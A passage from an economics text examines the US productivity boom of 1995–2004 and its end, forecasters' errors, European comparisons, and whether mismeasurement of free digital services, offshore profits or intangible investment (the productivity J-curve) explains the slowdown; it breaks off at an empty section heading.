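Productivity growth slowed in Europe while it rose in the United States, even though European firms could buy the same computers at similar prices. This suggests that falling chip prices were not enough to cause a boom. Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer compared output per hour across whole economies in *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (2008). Annual growth in the 15 countries that then made up the European Union fell from 2.4 percent in 1973–95 to 1.5 percent in 1995–2006. In the United States it rose from 1.2 to 2.3 percent. Services such as retailing and wholesaling accounted for much of the divergence.

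Differences in measurement probably explain only a little of the gap between American and European productivity growth. Some European statistical offices adjusted computer prices less for quality in the 1990s, which made their countries' real investment look smaller. But much of Europe's computer equipment was imported. A lower price index for imported computers raises both measured investment and measured imports, and since imports are subtracted, GDP hardly changes. The effect on GDP is larger for a country that makes its own computers and chips, as the United States did.

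Basu, Fernald and two coauthors compared the United States with Britain in *The Case of the Missing Productivity Growth* (2003). Britain also had an IT investment boom in the 1990s, but its TFP growth slowed, so a lack of investment could not explain the whole difference. They suggested that British firms might still have been bearing the costs of reorganizing around their new computers, while American firms, which had started earlier, were already seeing the benefits.

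Regulation could have had similar effects. A retailer that wants to copy Walmart needs permission to build large stores and the freedom to change jobs and working hours, and many European countries restricted one or the other. Labor rules alone are an unlikely explanation, though, since Britain's were among the loosest in Europe. Some of the European slowdown may also have had little to do with technology. Several countries brought large numbers of less experienced people into work in these years, which lowered average output per hour.

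The best evidence on management comes from *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), in which Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen studied workplaces in Britain. Those owned by American multinationals got more output from their IT than those owned by other foreign multinationals, especially in the industries behind the American boom. IT productivity also rose in British workplaces after American companies took them over. The paper linked the advantage to the way American firms hired, promoted and rewarded staff. British regulations and statistical methods cannot explain the difference, because they applied to all of these workplaces.

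## Why the boom ended and forecasters were slow to see it

If IT drove most of the boom, the boom could last only as long as IT kept adding as much to growth. In 2002 most forecasters expected productivity to grow by at least 2 percent a year for another decade, but after 2004 it grew about 1.5 percent a year. The forecasters understood the technology well, but a one-time gain and a lasting rise in growth can produce the same figures for years.

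### Level gains and lasting growth

Suppose productivity normally grows 1.5 percent a year, and a new technology eventually makes every worker 10 percent more productive. If that gain spreads evenly over ten years, it adds just under one percentage point a year (1.1 to the power of one-tenth is about 1.0096), raising growth to about 2.5 percent. In the eleventh year, growth drops back to 1.5 percent, even though the technology is still in use and works as well as ever.

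| Year | Output per hour with no new technology | With a 10 percent level gain over ten years | With a lasting rise in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 107.7 | 113.0 | 113.0 |
| 10 | 116.1 | 127.7 | 127.7 |
| 15 | 125.0 | 137.5 | 144.2 |
| 20 | 134.7 | 148.2 | 163.0 |

The last two columns are identical for the first ten years, so no test using only productivity data from those years could tell them apart.

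Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then tails off. Suppose the same 10 percent gain arrives in yearly steps of 0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 1.8, 1.8, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 points. Growth peaks at 3.3 percent in the fifth and sixth years, when about half the gain has arrived. Anyone who extrapolates from recent growth will therefore be most optimistic just before the effect starts to fade.

A technology can sustain faster growth only by raising the level of productivity again and again. In 1830 goods took three weeks to travel from New York to Chicago, mostly by canal, but by 1870 they took three days by rail (Ferguson and Wascher, 2004, *Lessons from Past Productivity Booms*). That was an enormous gain, but laying more track between the two cities could not produce it again.

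The boost to productivity growth from capital deepening is also temporary. When equipment gets cheaper, firms want more of it for each hour of work, and productivity grows faster while they build up to the new level. Anderson and Kliesen point out that the extra growth tapers off once firms reach that level, so long-run forecasts depend on how much of a boom came from capital deepening and how much from TFP.

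The growth-accounting equation shows how large the effect can be. In the long run capital grows about as fast as output. With that condition added, the equation for a simple economy becomes

long-run growth of labor productivity = growth of labor composition + (TFP growth ÷ labor's share of income).

If TFP grows 1 percent a year, labor earns two-thirds of income and workers' skills stay the same, productivity grows 1.5 percent a year. If firms then raise capital per hour by 4.5 percent a year for a while, capital deepening contributes 1.5 points, since capital earns a third of income, and productivity grows 2.5 percent. But capital is growing about 2 points a year faster than output. After ten years firms have about a fifth more capital for each dollar of output, and additional machines earn less. When firms slow their investment to match output, productivity growth returns to 1.5 percent,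 even though TFP growth never changed.

If equipment keeps getting cheaper, firms keep wanting more of it, and some of the extra growth continues. Forecasts made after 2000 therefore depended heavily on the future of computer chips.

### The forecasts

DeLong argued in 2001 that productivity growth would stay at its new, higher rate for at least a decade. Standard growth accounting estimates IT capital's contribution to economic growth by multiplying its share of income by its growth rate. That contribution was about half a point a year in the 1980s (3.3 percent times 14 percent) and 1.4 points by the late 1990s (7 percent times 20 percent). DeLong expected both the income share and the growth rate to hold up. The density of circuits on a chip had doubled about every 18 months for three decades, a pattern called Moore's law, and seemed likely to keep doing so for at least another decade.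 Even a firm that only replaced its old computers, for the same number of dollars, would get much more computing power.

The income share was harder to predict. Each lamp added to a house is worth less than the one before, and DeLong cited research by William Nordhaus showing that the price of light had fallen much faster than people's use of it had grown. Great progress in lighting had therefore done little for overall living standards. DeLong thought computers were different because each fall in price had opened up new uses. Governments first used them to calculate artillery tables, then large organizations used them for censuses and personnel records, airlines for reservations, and office workers for word processing and spreadsheets.

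Productivity growth stayed low after the boom ended, even as smartphones and cloud computing spread. DeLong was right that people would find more uses for cheap computing, but the argument also depended on each new use adding as much to measured output as the earlier ones had.

In *Information Technology and Productivity*, Oliner and Sichel (2002) made a more detailed estimate of long-run productivity growth. They chose a cautious and an optimistic value for each driver of growth, then calculated the rate that each set implied. Chip prices had fallen about 45 percent a year relative to other prices in 1996–2001. The cautious case assumed a decline of 31 percent a year, the average since 1974, and the optimistic case assumed 38 percent. Productivity grew 2.0 percent a year in the cautious case and 2.8 percent in the optimistic case. The optimistic rate was higher than actual growth in 1996–2001,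 despite slower progress in chips, because the IT industries would make up a larger part of the economy. IT accounted for about three-quarters of productivity growth in both cases.

Oliner and Sichel called these numbers "structured guesses" about roughly the next decade, and they also calculated more extreme cases. In one, growth would be only 1.5 to 1.75 percent if chip and computer prices fell at their historical average rates and the two industries shrank to their early-1990s shares of output. They considered this less likely than their main range, but it is close to what happened after 2004.

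Oliner and Sichel also collected ten other forecasts. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected growth of 2.25 percent, with a range of 1.3 to 3.0, but they used a broader definition of the economy. Oliner and Sichel suggest adding 0.15 percentage points to make their figure comparable with the others. Even Gordon expected 2.0 to 2.2 percent. The highest range, 2.6 to 3.2 percent, came from Kiley, who had estimated that computers' earlier contribution was negative. Oliner and Sichel saw considerable agreement that growth would stay fairly strong. But many of these economists applied similar methods to the same few years of data, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent forecasts would have been.

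Private forecasters were no more cautious. In its Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Philadelphia Fed asks every year about productivity growth over the next ten years. Kishor's 2026 review of the survey's record, *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, reports that the median answer had risen to 2.5 percent by 2004.

| Forecast | Forecast growth, % a year | Growth that followed, % a year |
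|---|---|---|
| Oliner and Sichel, 2002 | 2.0 to 2.8 | about 2.0 (2002–12) |
| Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2002, adjusted for comparison | 2.4 (range about 1.5 to 3.2) | about 2.0 (2002–12) |
| DeLong, 2002 | about 2.5, the pace of 1995–2000 | about 2.0 (2002–12) |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters, 2004 | 2.5 | 1.3 (Kishor's figure for the next decade) |
| Anderson and Kliesen, 2005 | 1.33 to 2.45 | about 1.5 (2004–19) |

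The 2002–12 figure is a rough calculation that combines the boom's rate of 3.5 percent a year up to 2004 with the slower averages afterward. By that measure the 2002 forecasts were not bad, and Oliner and Sichel's range just about includes the outcome, but the decade's average was that high only because it included the last two years of the boom. The forecasts made in 2004 covered a period without those years, and their median was more than a percentage point too high. Over ten years, a shortfall of that size leaves output per hour about 11 percent lower than expected.

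Anderson and Kliesen did better because they looked at what was driving growth. Chip prices had fallen about 38 percent relative to other prices in 2004, compared with about 65 percent a year in 1998–2000. They concluded that the optimistic scenario could be ruled out unless chip prices began to fall faster again. Their success was modest, because their forecast range included both a continued boom of sorts and a return to the slow growth of 1973–95.

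Forecasts of this kind are commonly off by about a percentage point. *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth*, a chart from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, measures the average error from assuming that nonfarm productivity will grow over the next five years at its past average rate. Using only the past year gives an average error of 1.25 points. Using five years reduces it to 0.86, but ten and twenty years do no better, and even a 40-year average is off by 0.76. In 2004 a 40-year average would have forecast growth of a little over 2 percent, which was closer than the professionals' 2.5 percent but still too high.

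### When growth slowed, and when people noticed

Nonfarm productivity growth fell from 3.5 percent a year in 2000–04 to 1.7 percent in 2004–07. In December 2004, just as the slowdown was starting, the New York Fed announced new work in which Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh saw little evidence that the technology-led resurgence was over. By 2008 Jorgenson and colleagues acknowledged that growth had slowed and that IT mattered less than before the dot-com crash. They still projected private-sector productivity growth of about 2.4 percent a year for the next decade, only moderately below the average since 1995.

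The recession then made the trend harder to see, because weak growth after the brief surge of 2009–10 looked like damage from the financial crisis. If the crisis had caused the slowdown, growth might recover once banks and consumers did.

John Fernald made the main case against this view in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2014). Growth in both labor productivity and TFP had slowed before the recession began, so the recession could not have started the slowdown. Fernald found that the slowdown was concentrated in industries that produced IT or used it intensively. If the housing and financial bubble had inflated the earlier figures, the slowdown should have been concentrated in the industries and states where the bubble was largest. The IT-producing and IT-intensive industries had also driven the acceleration of the 1990s, so Fernald interpreted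 the slowdown as a return to normal after almost a decade of exceptional gains. A growth model suggested that the trend was again close to its 1973–95 pace.

The evidence on timing is strong, although three years is a short period in such noisy data. The industry evidence is more open to interpretation. The extra growth stopped in roughly the industries where it had begun, which would happen after a one-time rise in the level of productivity had run its course, but also during a pause between two waves of gains from IT.

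Economists mostly accepted the lower trend between about 2010 and 2014. In 2010 Gordon projected productivity growth of 1.7 percent a year for the whole economy in 2007–27, compared with about 2.5 percent in 1995–2004. The Congressional Budget Office said in February 2014 that it had cut its projection of potential output, the amount the economy can produce without rising inflation, largely because it had reassessed trends that began before the recession. That September, a decade after growth slowed, DeLong (2014) wrote in *Potential Output and Total Factor Productivity since 2000* that he had come to accept, "slowly, hesitantly, and unwillingly," that Fernald's work required him to revise his view of technological change significantly.

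Kishor found the same delay in the survey of forecasters, both when growth rose and when it fell. Their ten-year forecast stayed at 1.5 percent from 1992 through 1998, while growth over the following decades was 2.1 to 2.7 percent. The forecast peaked as the boom was ending, then fell to 1.3 percent by 2023, when productivity may already have been picking up. By early 2026 it had risen to 1.8 percent. Kishor concludes that forecasters follow the recent past closely and miss the turning points.

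The arithmetic of long averages explains much of the delay. Suppose growth drops overnight from 3.1 to 1.5 percent and a forecaster relies on the average of the past ten years. After three years that average is still 2.6 percent, and it takes another seven to reach 1.5. Kishor defends the forecasters of the 1990s on similar grounds. In February 1997 official data put growth over the previous ten years at 0.7 percent a year, so a forecast of 1.5 percent was optimistic by the evidence of the time. The forecasters of 2004 had less excuse. By then the data were correct on the main facts about the boom, and the mistake was to assume that it would continue.

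### Why it slowed

The best explanation for the start of the slowdown is that businesses had already made their gains from IT, which fits both when and where it began. Retailers that had copied Walmart's methods of tracking and moving goods could not get the same savings again. Progress in chips had also slowed from the exceptional pace of the late 1990s. But IT's measured contribution to growth had already fallen after 2000, so this explanation works only if some of the growth of 2000–04 was a delayed benefit of earlier IT investment. That is plausible but hard to measure. Some economists also suspect that official statistics missed part of the later growth.

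Weak investment after 2008 contributed to the slow growth of the 2010s. Labor productivity growth was about 1.6 percentage points lower in 2007–19 than during the boom. Slower TFP growth accounts for about one point of that decline, and slower growth in capital per hour and in workers' skills accounts for the remaining 0.6 points or so. A common view is that firms had put off buying equipment because they were damaged by the financial crisis or short of customers.

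But slower TFP growth would itself have reduced investment, because firms need less new capital when output grows more slowly. In the long-run equation above, with labor earning two-thirds of income, a one-point fall in TFP growth lowers labor productivity growth by 1.5 points, which is nearly the whole slowdown. The calculation is crude, since the economy was not on its long-run path during the boom or after the crisis, but it shows that weak investment could have been mostly a result of slower TFP growth. Weak investment caused by the crisis also cannot explain the slowdown of 2004–07, which came before the crisis.

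Another explanation is that the American economy had become less dynamic. New firms matter for productivity because the good ones grow and draw workers away from less efficient rivals. The share of firms that were new had been falling since about 1980, and Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and their coauthors found that established businesses had also become slower to expand when their productivity rose. This long decline can't by itself explain why the boom ended when it did, because it continued throughout the boom. The timing fits better in the high-tech sector, where the number of fast-growing young firms being formed rose in the 1990s and fell after 2000. But it's unclear which was the cause and which the effect, because people also start fewer technology companies when they see fewer opportunities.

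This decline was easy to miss at the time because the economy had grown, and new firms were a smaller share of the total even though there were more of them. Ferguson and Wascher noted that more than 700,000 businesses a year had incorporated in the 1990s, about twice the pace of the 1970s, and took this as a sign of how fast technology was creating new ventures.

Research may also have become less productive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in agriculture and medicine. If each improvement takes more work than the last, growth slows unless research spending keeps rising quickly. This helps explain why growth has been lower than in the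 1950s and 1960s, and why a boom is hard to sustain. But the decline was gradual and already under way during the boom, so it cannot account for a sudden drop around 2004.

### How earlier booms ended

Ferguson, then vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Wascher, a Fed economist, identified three earlier booms in US nonfarm productivity. The figures before 1948 are estimates by the economist John Kendrick and are less reliable, especially for total factor productivity.

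| Period | Labor productivity growth, % a year | TFP growth, % a year | Contribution of capital deepening and labor composition, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873–90 (boom) | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1890–1917 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1917–27 (boom) | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 1927–48 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 1948–73 (boom) | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 1973–95 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Every boom had a prominent technology behind it, usually one that was already old. Steam power, railroads and the telegraph drove the growth of the late nineteenth century. Electric motors transformed factories in the 1920s, four decades after the first power plant opened in 1882. The postwar boom drew on plastics, jet engines, highways and other advances, many of them from the 1930s and the war. But important inventions also appeared in slow periods. Ferguson and Wascher concluded that a boom also needed firms willing to reorganize, new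 kinds of finance that suited them, and workers with the right skills. Steam power and railroads, for example, let factories serve distant markets, but to do so firms had to become much larger and build management hierarchies.

Electrification looks very much like a one-time gain in the level of productivity. With a motor on each machine, a factory could arrange its equipment to suit the flow of materials instead of the shafts and belts that carried power from a central engine. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory horsepower in 1899 and more than 80 percent in 1929, so little of that gain remained by then. Even so, TFP grew 1.7 percent a year over the next two decades, through depression and war. Nearly half of the slowdown in labor productivity growth after 1927 came from the collapse of capital deepening, which played little part in the slowdown after 1973.

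Ferguson and Wascher tested three common theories of why booms end and found no clear pattern. Overinvestment fits the 1920s, when carmakers and electric utilities built too much capacity, but they found little evidence of it in the late 1800s or the 1960s. An outside shock fits 1973, when oil prices jumped, though growth may have started to slow some years earlier. They found little evidence for the third theory, that innovation had run short. Research spending slowed in the late 1960s, but not by enough to explain much of what followed. Severe recessions came at the end of all three booms, but that pattern resulted from Ferguson and Wascher's choice to measure the booms between similar points in the business cycle.

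The choice of periods is also debatable. Gordon saw one great wave of productivity growth that began in the late 1800s and faded around 1970, rather than three separate booms. On Ferguson and Wascher's dates, the booms lasted 17, 10 and 25 years, so a boom of similar length that began in 1995 could have ended anywhere between 2005 and 2020. When Ferguson presented the work in January 2004, productivity was still growing fast despite the dot-com crash and the attacks of September 11. Patent applications and industrial research were also rising rapidly. Ferguson and Wascher took this as a sign that innovation would remain an important source of growth, but productivity growth began to slow that year even as patents and research spending rose.

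## Whether official figures missed the gains

Smartphones, social networks and free online maps spread during the same years in which measured productivity growth fell back to its old pace. Some economists, including Martin Feldstein and Joel Mokyr, took this as a sign that the slowdown was partly an illusion because statisticians were failing to count the new products. Their critics accept that the statistics miss some growth but question whether they missed more after 2004 than before.

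As with computer prices in the 1990s, a constant error in measured growth would not affect the change in growth between two periods. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, put growth in business output per hour at 3.26 percent a year in 1995–2004 and 1.44 percent in 2004–14. To explain the whole slowdown, the error would have had to grow by 1.82 percentage points from the first period to the second.

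The earlier measurement error was probably large. Cell phones entered the consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had fallen by about 80 percent. In the 1990s the Boskin Commission, which reviewed the index for the Senate, estimated that the index missed quality improvements in new goods worth at least 0.5 percent a year.

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, estimated the dollar value of the output lost to the slowdown. Nonfarm productivity growth averaged 0.711 percent a quarter in 1995–2004 and 0.330 percent from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015. Over 43 quarters, the difference compounds to 17.8 percent of output. Using a productivity measure that covers the whole economy, which slowed a little less, Syverson estimated the missing output at $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 a person. For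 mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown, official figures would have to have missed that much value in things people had in 2015 but not in 2004.

### Services without a price

GDP counts what people buy. Google's search engine and Facebook charge their users nothing, so the national accounts include only the advertising that pays for them. Statisticians treat that advertising as a cost of producing whatever the advertisers sell, so none of the service counts as household consumption.

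One way to value a free service is by the time people spend on it. Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow used 2005 data, in which the internet's share of Americans' time was 30 times its share of their income. They estimated that it could be worth as much as 3 percent of "full income", which is ordinary income plus the value of leisure time. Syverson updated the calculation for 2015. Disposable income was $42,100 a person, and 10.8 hours of leisure a day, valued at the average after-tax wage of $21.90, was worth another $86,300. Three percent of the total is about $3,850 a person. After limiting this to the 80 percent of people with broadband at home and subtracting the benefit people already had in 2004, Syverson got a total of $842 billion.

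Other researchers based their estimates on what households pay for broadband. People need a connection to use free online services, so how much they are willing to pay for it partly reflects what the services are worth to them. The table gives Syverson's updates of these estimates.

| What researchers valued | Value in 2015, $ billion | Share of the missing $2.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from dial-up to broadband | 17–26 | 1% or less |
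| Demand for broadband (two studies) | 54–96 | 2–4% |
| Demand for broadband, from detailed household data | up to 132 | 5% |
| Time spent online, increase since 2004 | 842 | 31% |

Even the largest estimate covers less than a third of the gap, and it relies on generous assumptions, such as valuing every free hour at the average wage, even for people without jobs.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh estimated that the value of free digital services rose by an average of $25.2 billion a year from 2002 to 2011, equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of annual business output growth. If all of this increase should be counted as output, and official figures missed nothing similar during the boom, it would offset about a sixth of the slowdown.

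Byrne and colleagues argue that most of the value people get from free online services does not belong in GDP. GDP includes the soccer ball a parent buys but has never included the afternoon spent playing with it. An evening on YouTube is also mostly the user's own time, combined with a purchased phone and internet connection. They would add only the unmeasured improvement in the connection, which they estimate would raise growth by 0.01 percentage points a year in 1995–2004 and 0.04 points afterward.

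An evening on YouTube should count in a measure of whether life has improved, but not in a measure of what an hour of paid work produces, which is what matters for wages and tax revenue. But some activity leaves GDP without anyone being worse off, as when people use tax software instead of a paid preparer, or WhatsApp instead of a phone company. Such shifts were common long before the internet. In the early twentieth century, for example, households paid servants for work that families later did themselves.

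Asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service measures its total value, which may be enormous even if the service hasn't improved for years. But growth depends only on how much that value rises.

Leonard Nakamura and Rachel Soloveichik have proposed including free media in GDP by treating it as barter, in which households watch advertisements in exchange for entertainment or information. They would value the content at its production cost. Counting free media this way, including traditional media, would raise the level of GDP by about 0.5 percent but hardly affect growth. Advertising is about 1.3 percent of business output, and in 2004–13 it grew only about half a percentage point a year faster than that output. The effect on growth is therefore 0.013 × 0.5, or less than 0.01 percentage points a year.

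### Products that replace others

When a new product drives an old one off the market, price collectors can no longer track the old product's price. Statistical agencies usually assume that it changed as much as the prices of similar products still on sale. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues point out in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2018) that this assumption probably overstates inflation, because new products usually win customers by offering better value.

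In one example, 80 percent of products don't change and their prices rise 4 percent. Existing producers improve another 10 percent of products, and new producers replace the remaining 10 percent with better ones. Quality-adjusted prices fall 6 percent in both groups, so true inflation is 2 percent. A statistician who leaves out the replaced products gets 2.9 percent. If total spending rises 4 percent, real output grows 2 percent, but the official figure is 1.1 percent.

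Nobody can observe the missing price changes directly, so Aghion and colleagues inferred them from market shares. If newcomers offer better value than the price indexes suggest, surviving businesses should lose customers to them. In their model,

missing growth = ln(survivors' previous market share ÷ their current share) ÷ (σ − 1),

where σ measures how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. If σ is 3 and the survivors' share shrinks 2 percent in a year, missing growth is about 1 percentage point. With a higher σ, a smaller advantage would have been enough to attract the same customers, so the estimate is lower.

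They measured market shares by employment at private nonfarm workplaces and counted a workplace as new until it was five years old. The table compares the results with official TFP growth, which they express so that it is comparable to labor productivity growth in the long-run equation above.

| Period | Measured growth, % a year | Missing growth, points | Corrected growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
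| 1983–95 | 1.80 | 0.52 | 2.32 |
| 1996–2005 | 2.68 | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| 2006–13 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.63 |

By this estimate, official figures missed more than a fifth of all growth over the three decades. But missing growth rose by only 0.17 points after 2005, a tenth of the 1.70-point drop in measured growth.

The size of that increase depends on the measure of market share. With payroll rather than employment, missing growth rose from 0.31 to 0.73 points, which would account for a quarter of the slowdown. With new workplaces counted as survivors immediately rather than after five years, missing growth fell instead, from 0.27 to 0.14 points.

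Their method also assumes that established workplaces don't launch products that are new to the market or that replace a rival's. An electronics factory that switched from pagers to smartphones would count as a survivor, so the method could miss much of the innovation in manufacturing. It finds almost no missing growth there, while hotels, restaurants and shops account for more than 60 percent of the total. In the information sector, missing growth rose from 0.90 to 1.90 points a year, but the sector employs so few people that its contribution to the national figure rose only from 0.02 to 0.04 points.

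### Profits booked abroad

Suppose a company designs a phone in California and earns $200 on each one from its patents. If it has transferred the patents to a subsidiary in Ireland, the $200 may count as Irish output, while the designers' hours still count as American. US productivity then looks lower than it is, and its measured growth is too low as long as the share of profits that companies move abroad keeps rising.

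In *Offshore Profit Shifting and Domestic Productivity Measurement* (2017), Fatih Guvenen and coauthors adjusted output for profits shifted offshore. The correction raised productivity growth by 0.09 percentage points a year in 1994–2004 and by 0.24 points in 2004–08, then lowered it by 0.09 points a year after 2008. It therefore removes about 0.15 points a year from the slowdown in 2004–08, which the financial crisis can't explain. But if the post-2008 figure held through 2014, the correction averaged only about 0.04 points a year over 2004–14, less than in 1994–2004, so it makes the slowdown over the whole decade slightly worse.

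### The slowdown with the errors corrected

Byrne and colleagues estimated as many of the errors as they could in both periods. The table shows how each correction changes labor productivity growth in the business sector.

| Points a year | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published growth | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Computers and communications equipment | +0.27 | +0.13 | +0.14 |
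| Specialized equipment and software | +0.11 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Other intangible capital | +0.11 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Internet access, e-commerce, globalization and fracking | about −0.10 | about +0.10 | about −0.20 |
| Corrected growth | about 3.65 | about 1.72 | about 1.93 |

The corrections raise growth in both periods but make the slowdown slightly larger. The result for computers is surprising because the official price index had become less accurate, falling too slowly by about 8 points a year in 1995–2004 and about 12 points in 2004–14. But American production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9 percent of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5 percent in 2014. As a rough illustration, an 8-point error on 2.9 percent of output lowers measured growth by 0.23 points, while a 12-point error on 0.5 percent lowers it by only 0.06. Errors in the prices of imported computers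 hardly affect GDP, as explained in the comparison with Europe.

Globalization made the boom look stronger than it was. When companies switched from American suppliers to cheaper foreign ones, the price indexes missed most of the saving. Statisticians therefore underestimated import growth, which led them to overestimate the growth of American output by about 0.10 percentage points a year in 1995–2004 but only 0.02 points afterward.

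The corrections make even less difference to TFP, because they raise the growth of capital as well as output.

The pattern across industries is also evidence against mismeasurement as the main cause of the slowdown. Productivity growth slowed in about two-thirds of industries, including utilities, retailing and most of manufacturing, where output is relatively easy to measure. The economy's shift toward services did not cause the slowdown either. Byrne and colleagues recalculated total factor productivity growth with each industry's weight fixed at its 1987 level and got almost the same result.

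Their corrections are least certain for software and specialized equipment, which grew from 57 to 68 percent of IT investment. They therefore assumed, as an extreme case, that software prices fell 5 percentage points a year faster than the official index showed after 2004, but not before. This assumption raised labor productivity growth after 2004 by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### Other countries, digital industries and national income

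Syverson also compared countries to check whether the slowdown was an illusion. If statisticians were missing the benefits of digital technology, countries that used more of it should have had larger slowdowns. Productivity growth fell in 29 of 30 advanced economies after 2004, from an average of 2.6 percent a year to 1.4 percent, with Spain the only exception. But the size of the slowdown was not clearly related to the share of households with broadband or to the share of the economy that produced information technology.

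With only about 25 countries, this comparison can rule out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one. The broadband estimates are consistent with a slowdown up to about 0.7 points larger in a country where 80 percent of households had broadband than in one where 40 percent did. The test based on IT production is even weaker, because it can't rule out a slowdown about 1.2 points larger in a country where IT's share of the economy was four points higher. That difference is as large as the average slowdown.

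The arithmetic for the digital industries is more persuasive. Computer manufacturing, computer services and the whole information sector, including telecommunications and film, made up 7.7 percent of US GDP in 2004. Their real value added grew 64 percent by 2015. If they had also produced the missing $2.7 trillion, their real value added would have grown almost fivefold, and output per worker would have risen 363 percent. Output per worker rose 83 percent in durable-goods manufacturing, the leading sector in the 1995–2004 boom.

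Some of the missing gains could be in other industries that use digital products. To allow for this, Syverson repeated the calculation with the digital industries' total sales, which include what they sell to other businesses. Real sales would have had to triple, instead of rising 40 percent, to account for the missing gains.

Syverson also compared national income with national output, which should be equal in principle but which statisticians estimate from different sources. If companies pay people to make products and then give the products away, the wages count as income but the products don't count as output. Income did exceed output in 2005–14, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP. However, income had already overtaken output in 1998, in the middle of the boom, and the gains since 2004 had gone to profits. Employees' share of income fell by 2.2 percentage points between 2004 and 2014,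 which is hard to reconcile with companies paying workers to make free products.

Defenders of the mismeasurement view can argue that several modest errors add up, but the errors partly offset one another. Counting free services in full would reduce the slowdown by about 0.3 points, and using the main estimate by Aghion and colleagues would reduce it by another 0.17, together about a quarter of the slowdown. The corrections for computers, software and other investment would increase it by 0.3 points.

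The mismeasurement argument is stronger as a claim about well-being than about output. Byrne and colleagues accept that technology may have improved leisure faster than paid work. If so, productivity has become a poorer guide to how well people live, even if it still reflects fairly well what they produce on the job.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) makes a different measurement argument, about what firms build for themselves. It starts from the idea that general-purpose technologies need a great deal of other investment before they pay off. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes such technologies as widely used, continually improving and a source of further innovations. To benefit from one, a firm has to redesign its processes and train its staff. National accounts mostly treat this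 work as an ordinary cost, although it creates something the firm will use for years.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year, for a total output of $10 million. It adopts a free software system and has to redesign its work to suit. The firm moves five workers from production to the redesign in the first year, ten in the second and five in the third, losing $2 million of output in total. In the fourth year, everyone is back in their old jobs and the new process begins. If the $2 million investment earns 20 percent a year, enough to cover depreciation and a normal profit, annual output rises by $400,000.

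| Year | Workers on redesign | Recorded output, $ million | Unrecorded investment, $ million | Recorded productivity growth, % | True productivity growth, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 | −5.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | +5.6 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 10.4 | 0.0 | +9.5 | +4.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Hours and recorded capital never change, so measured TFP follows recorded output. It falls to 10 percent below its starting level and then climbs to 4 percent above it, in a rough J shape. True TFP stays flat throughout, because the firm was producing a valuable asset in the first three years and the 4 percent fourth-year gain over the starting level is the return on that asset. All of the recorded growth in the third year, and more than half of it in the fourth, comes from people going back to their old jobs.

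For a whole economy, the gap between true and measured TFP growth is roughly

(unrecorded investment's share of output × its extra growth) − (unrecorded capital's share of income × its extra growth).

In the first term, extra growth means growth beyond that of recorded output. In the second, it means growth beyond that of recorded inputs. Early on, investment grows fast and there is little unrecorded capital, so the gap is positive and official figures understate TFP growth. Later, investment levels off while firms draw on the capital they have built, so the gap turns negative and official figures overstate TFP growth.

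Unrecorded investment holds down measured growth only while it keeps growing. If the firm in the example had kept ten people on the redesign indefinitely, its recorded productivity would have stopped falling after the second year. To hide one percentage point of growth a year for a decade, unrecorded investment would have to rise by at least 10 percent of output.

Byrne and colleagues use the same algebra to show that unrecorded investment eventually has the opposite effect. If it grows faster than other investment for long enough, the capital it creates will grow equally fast. Capital's share of income is larger than investment's share of output, so counting the missing capital lowers TFP growth by more than counting the missing investment raises it, and true TFP growth is lower than the official figure.

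Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the unrecorded investment that accompanied research, software and computer hardware. With this investment included, total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The published version of the paper (2021) also gives the 15.9 percent figure and links it to computer hardware and software. They found large, ongoing effects for software and smaller ones for hardware.

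The gap between corrected and official TFP was already 11.3 percent in 2004 and grew to 15.9 percent over the next 13 years, so the J-curve correction adds only about 0.3 points a year to TFP growth after 2004. In the data that Byrne and colleagues used, TFP growth had slowed by 1.3 points. The correction therefore accounts for at most about a quarter of the slowdown, unless official figures had overstated growth during the boom. It accounts for less if some of the 11.3 percent gap opened during the boom, as seems likely.

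### Testing the J-curve

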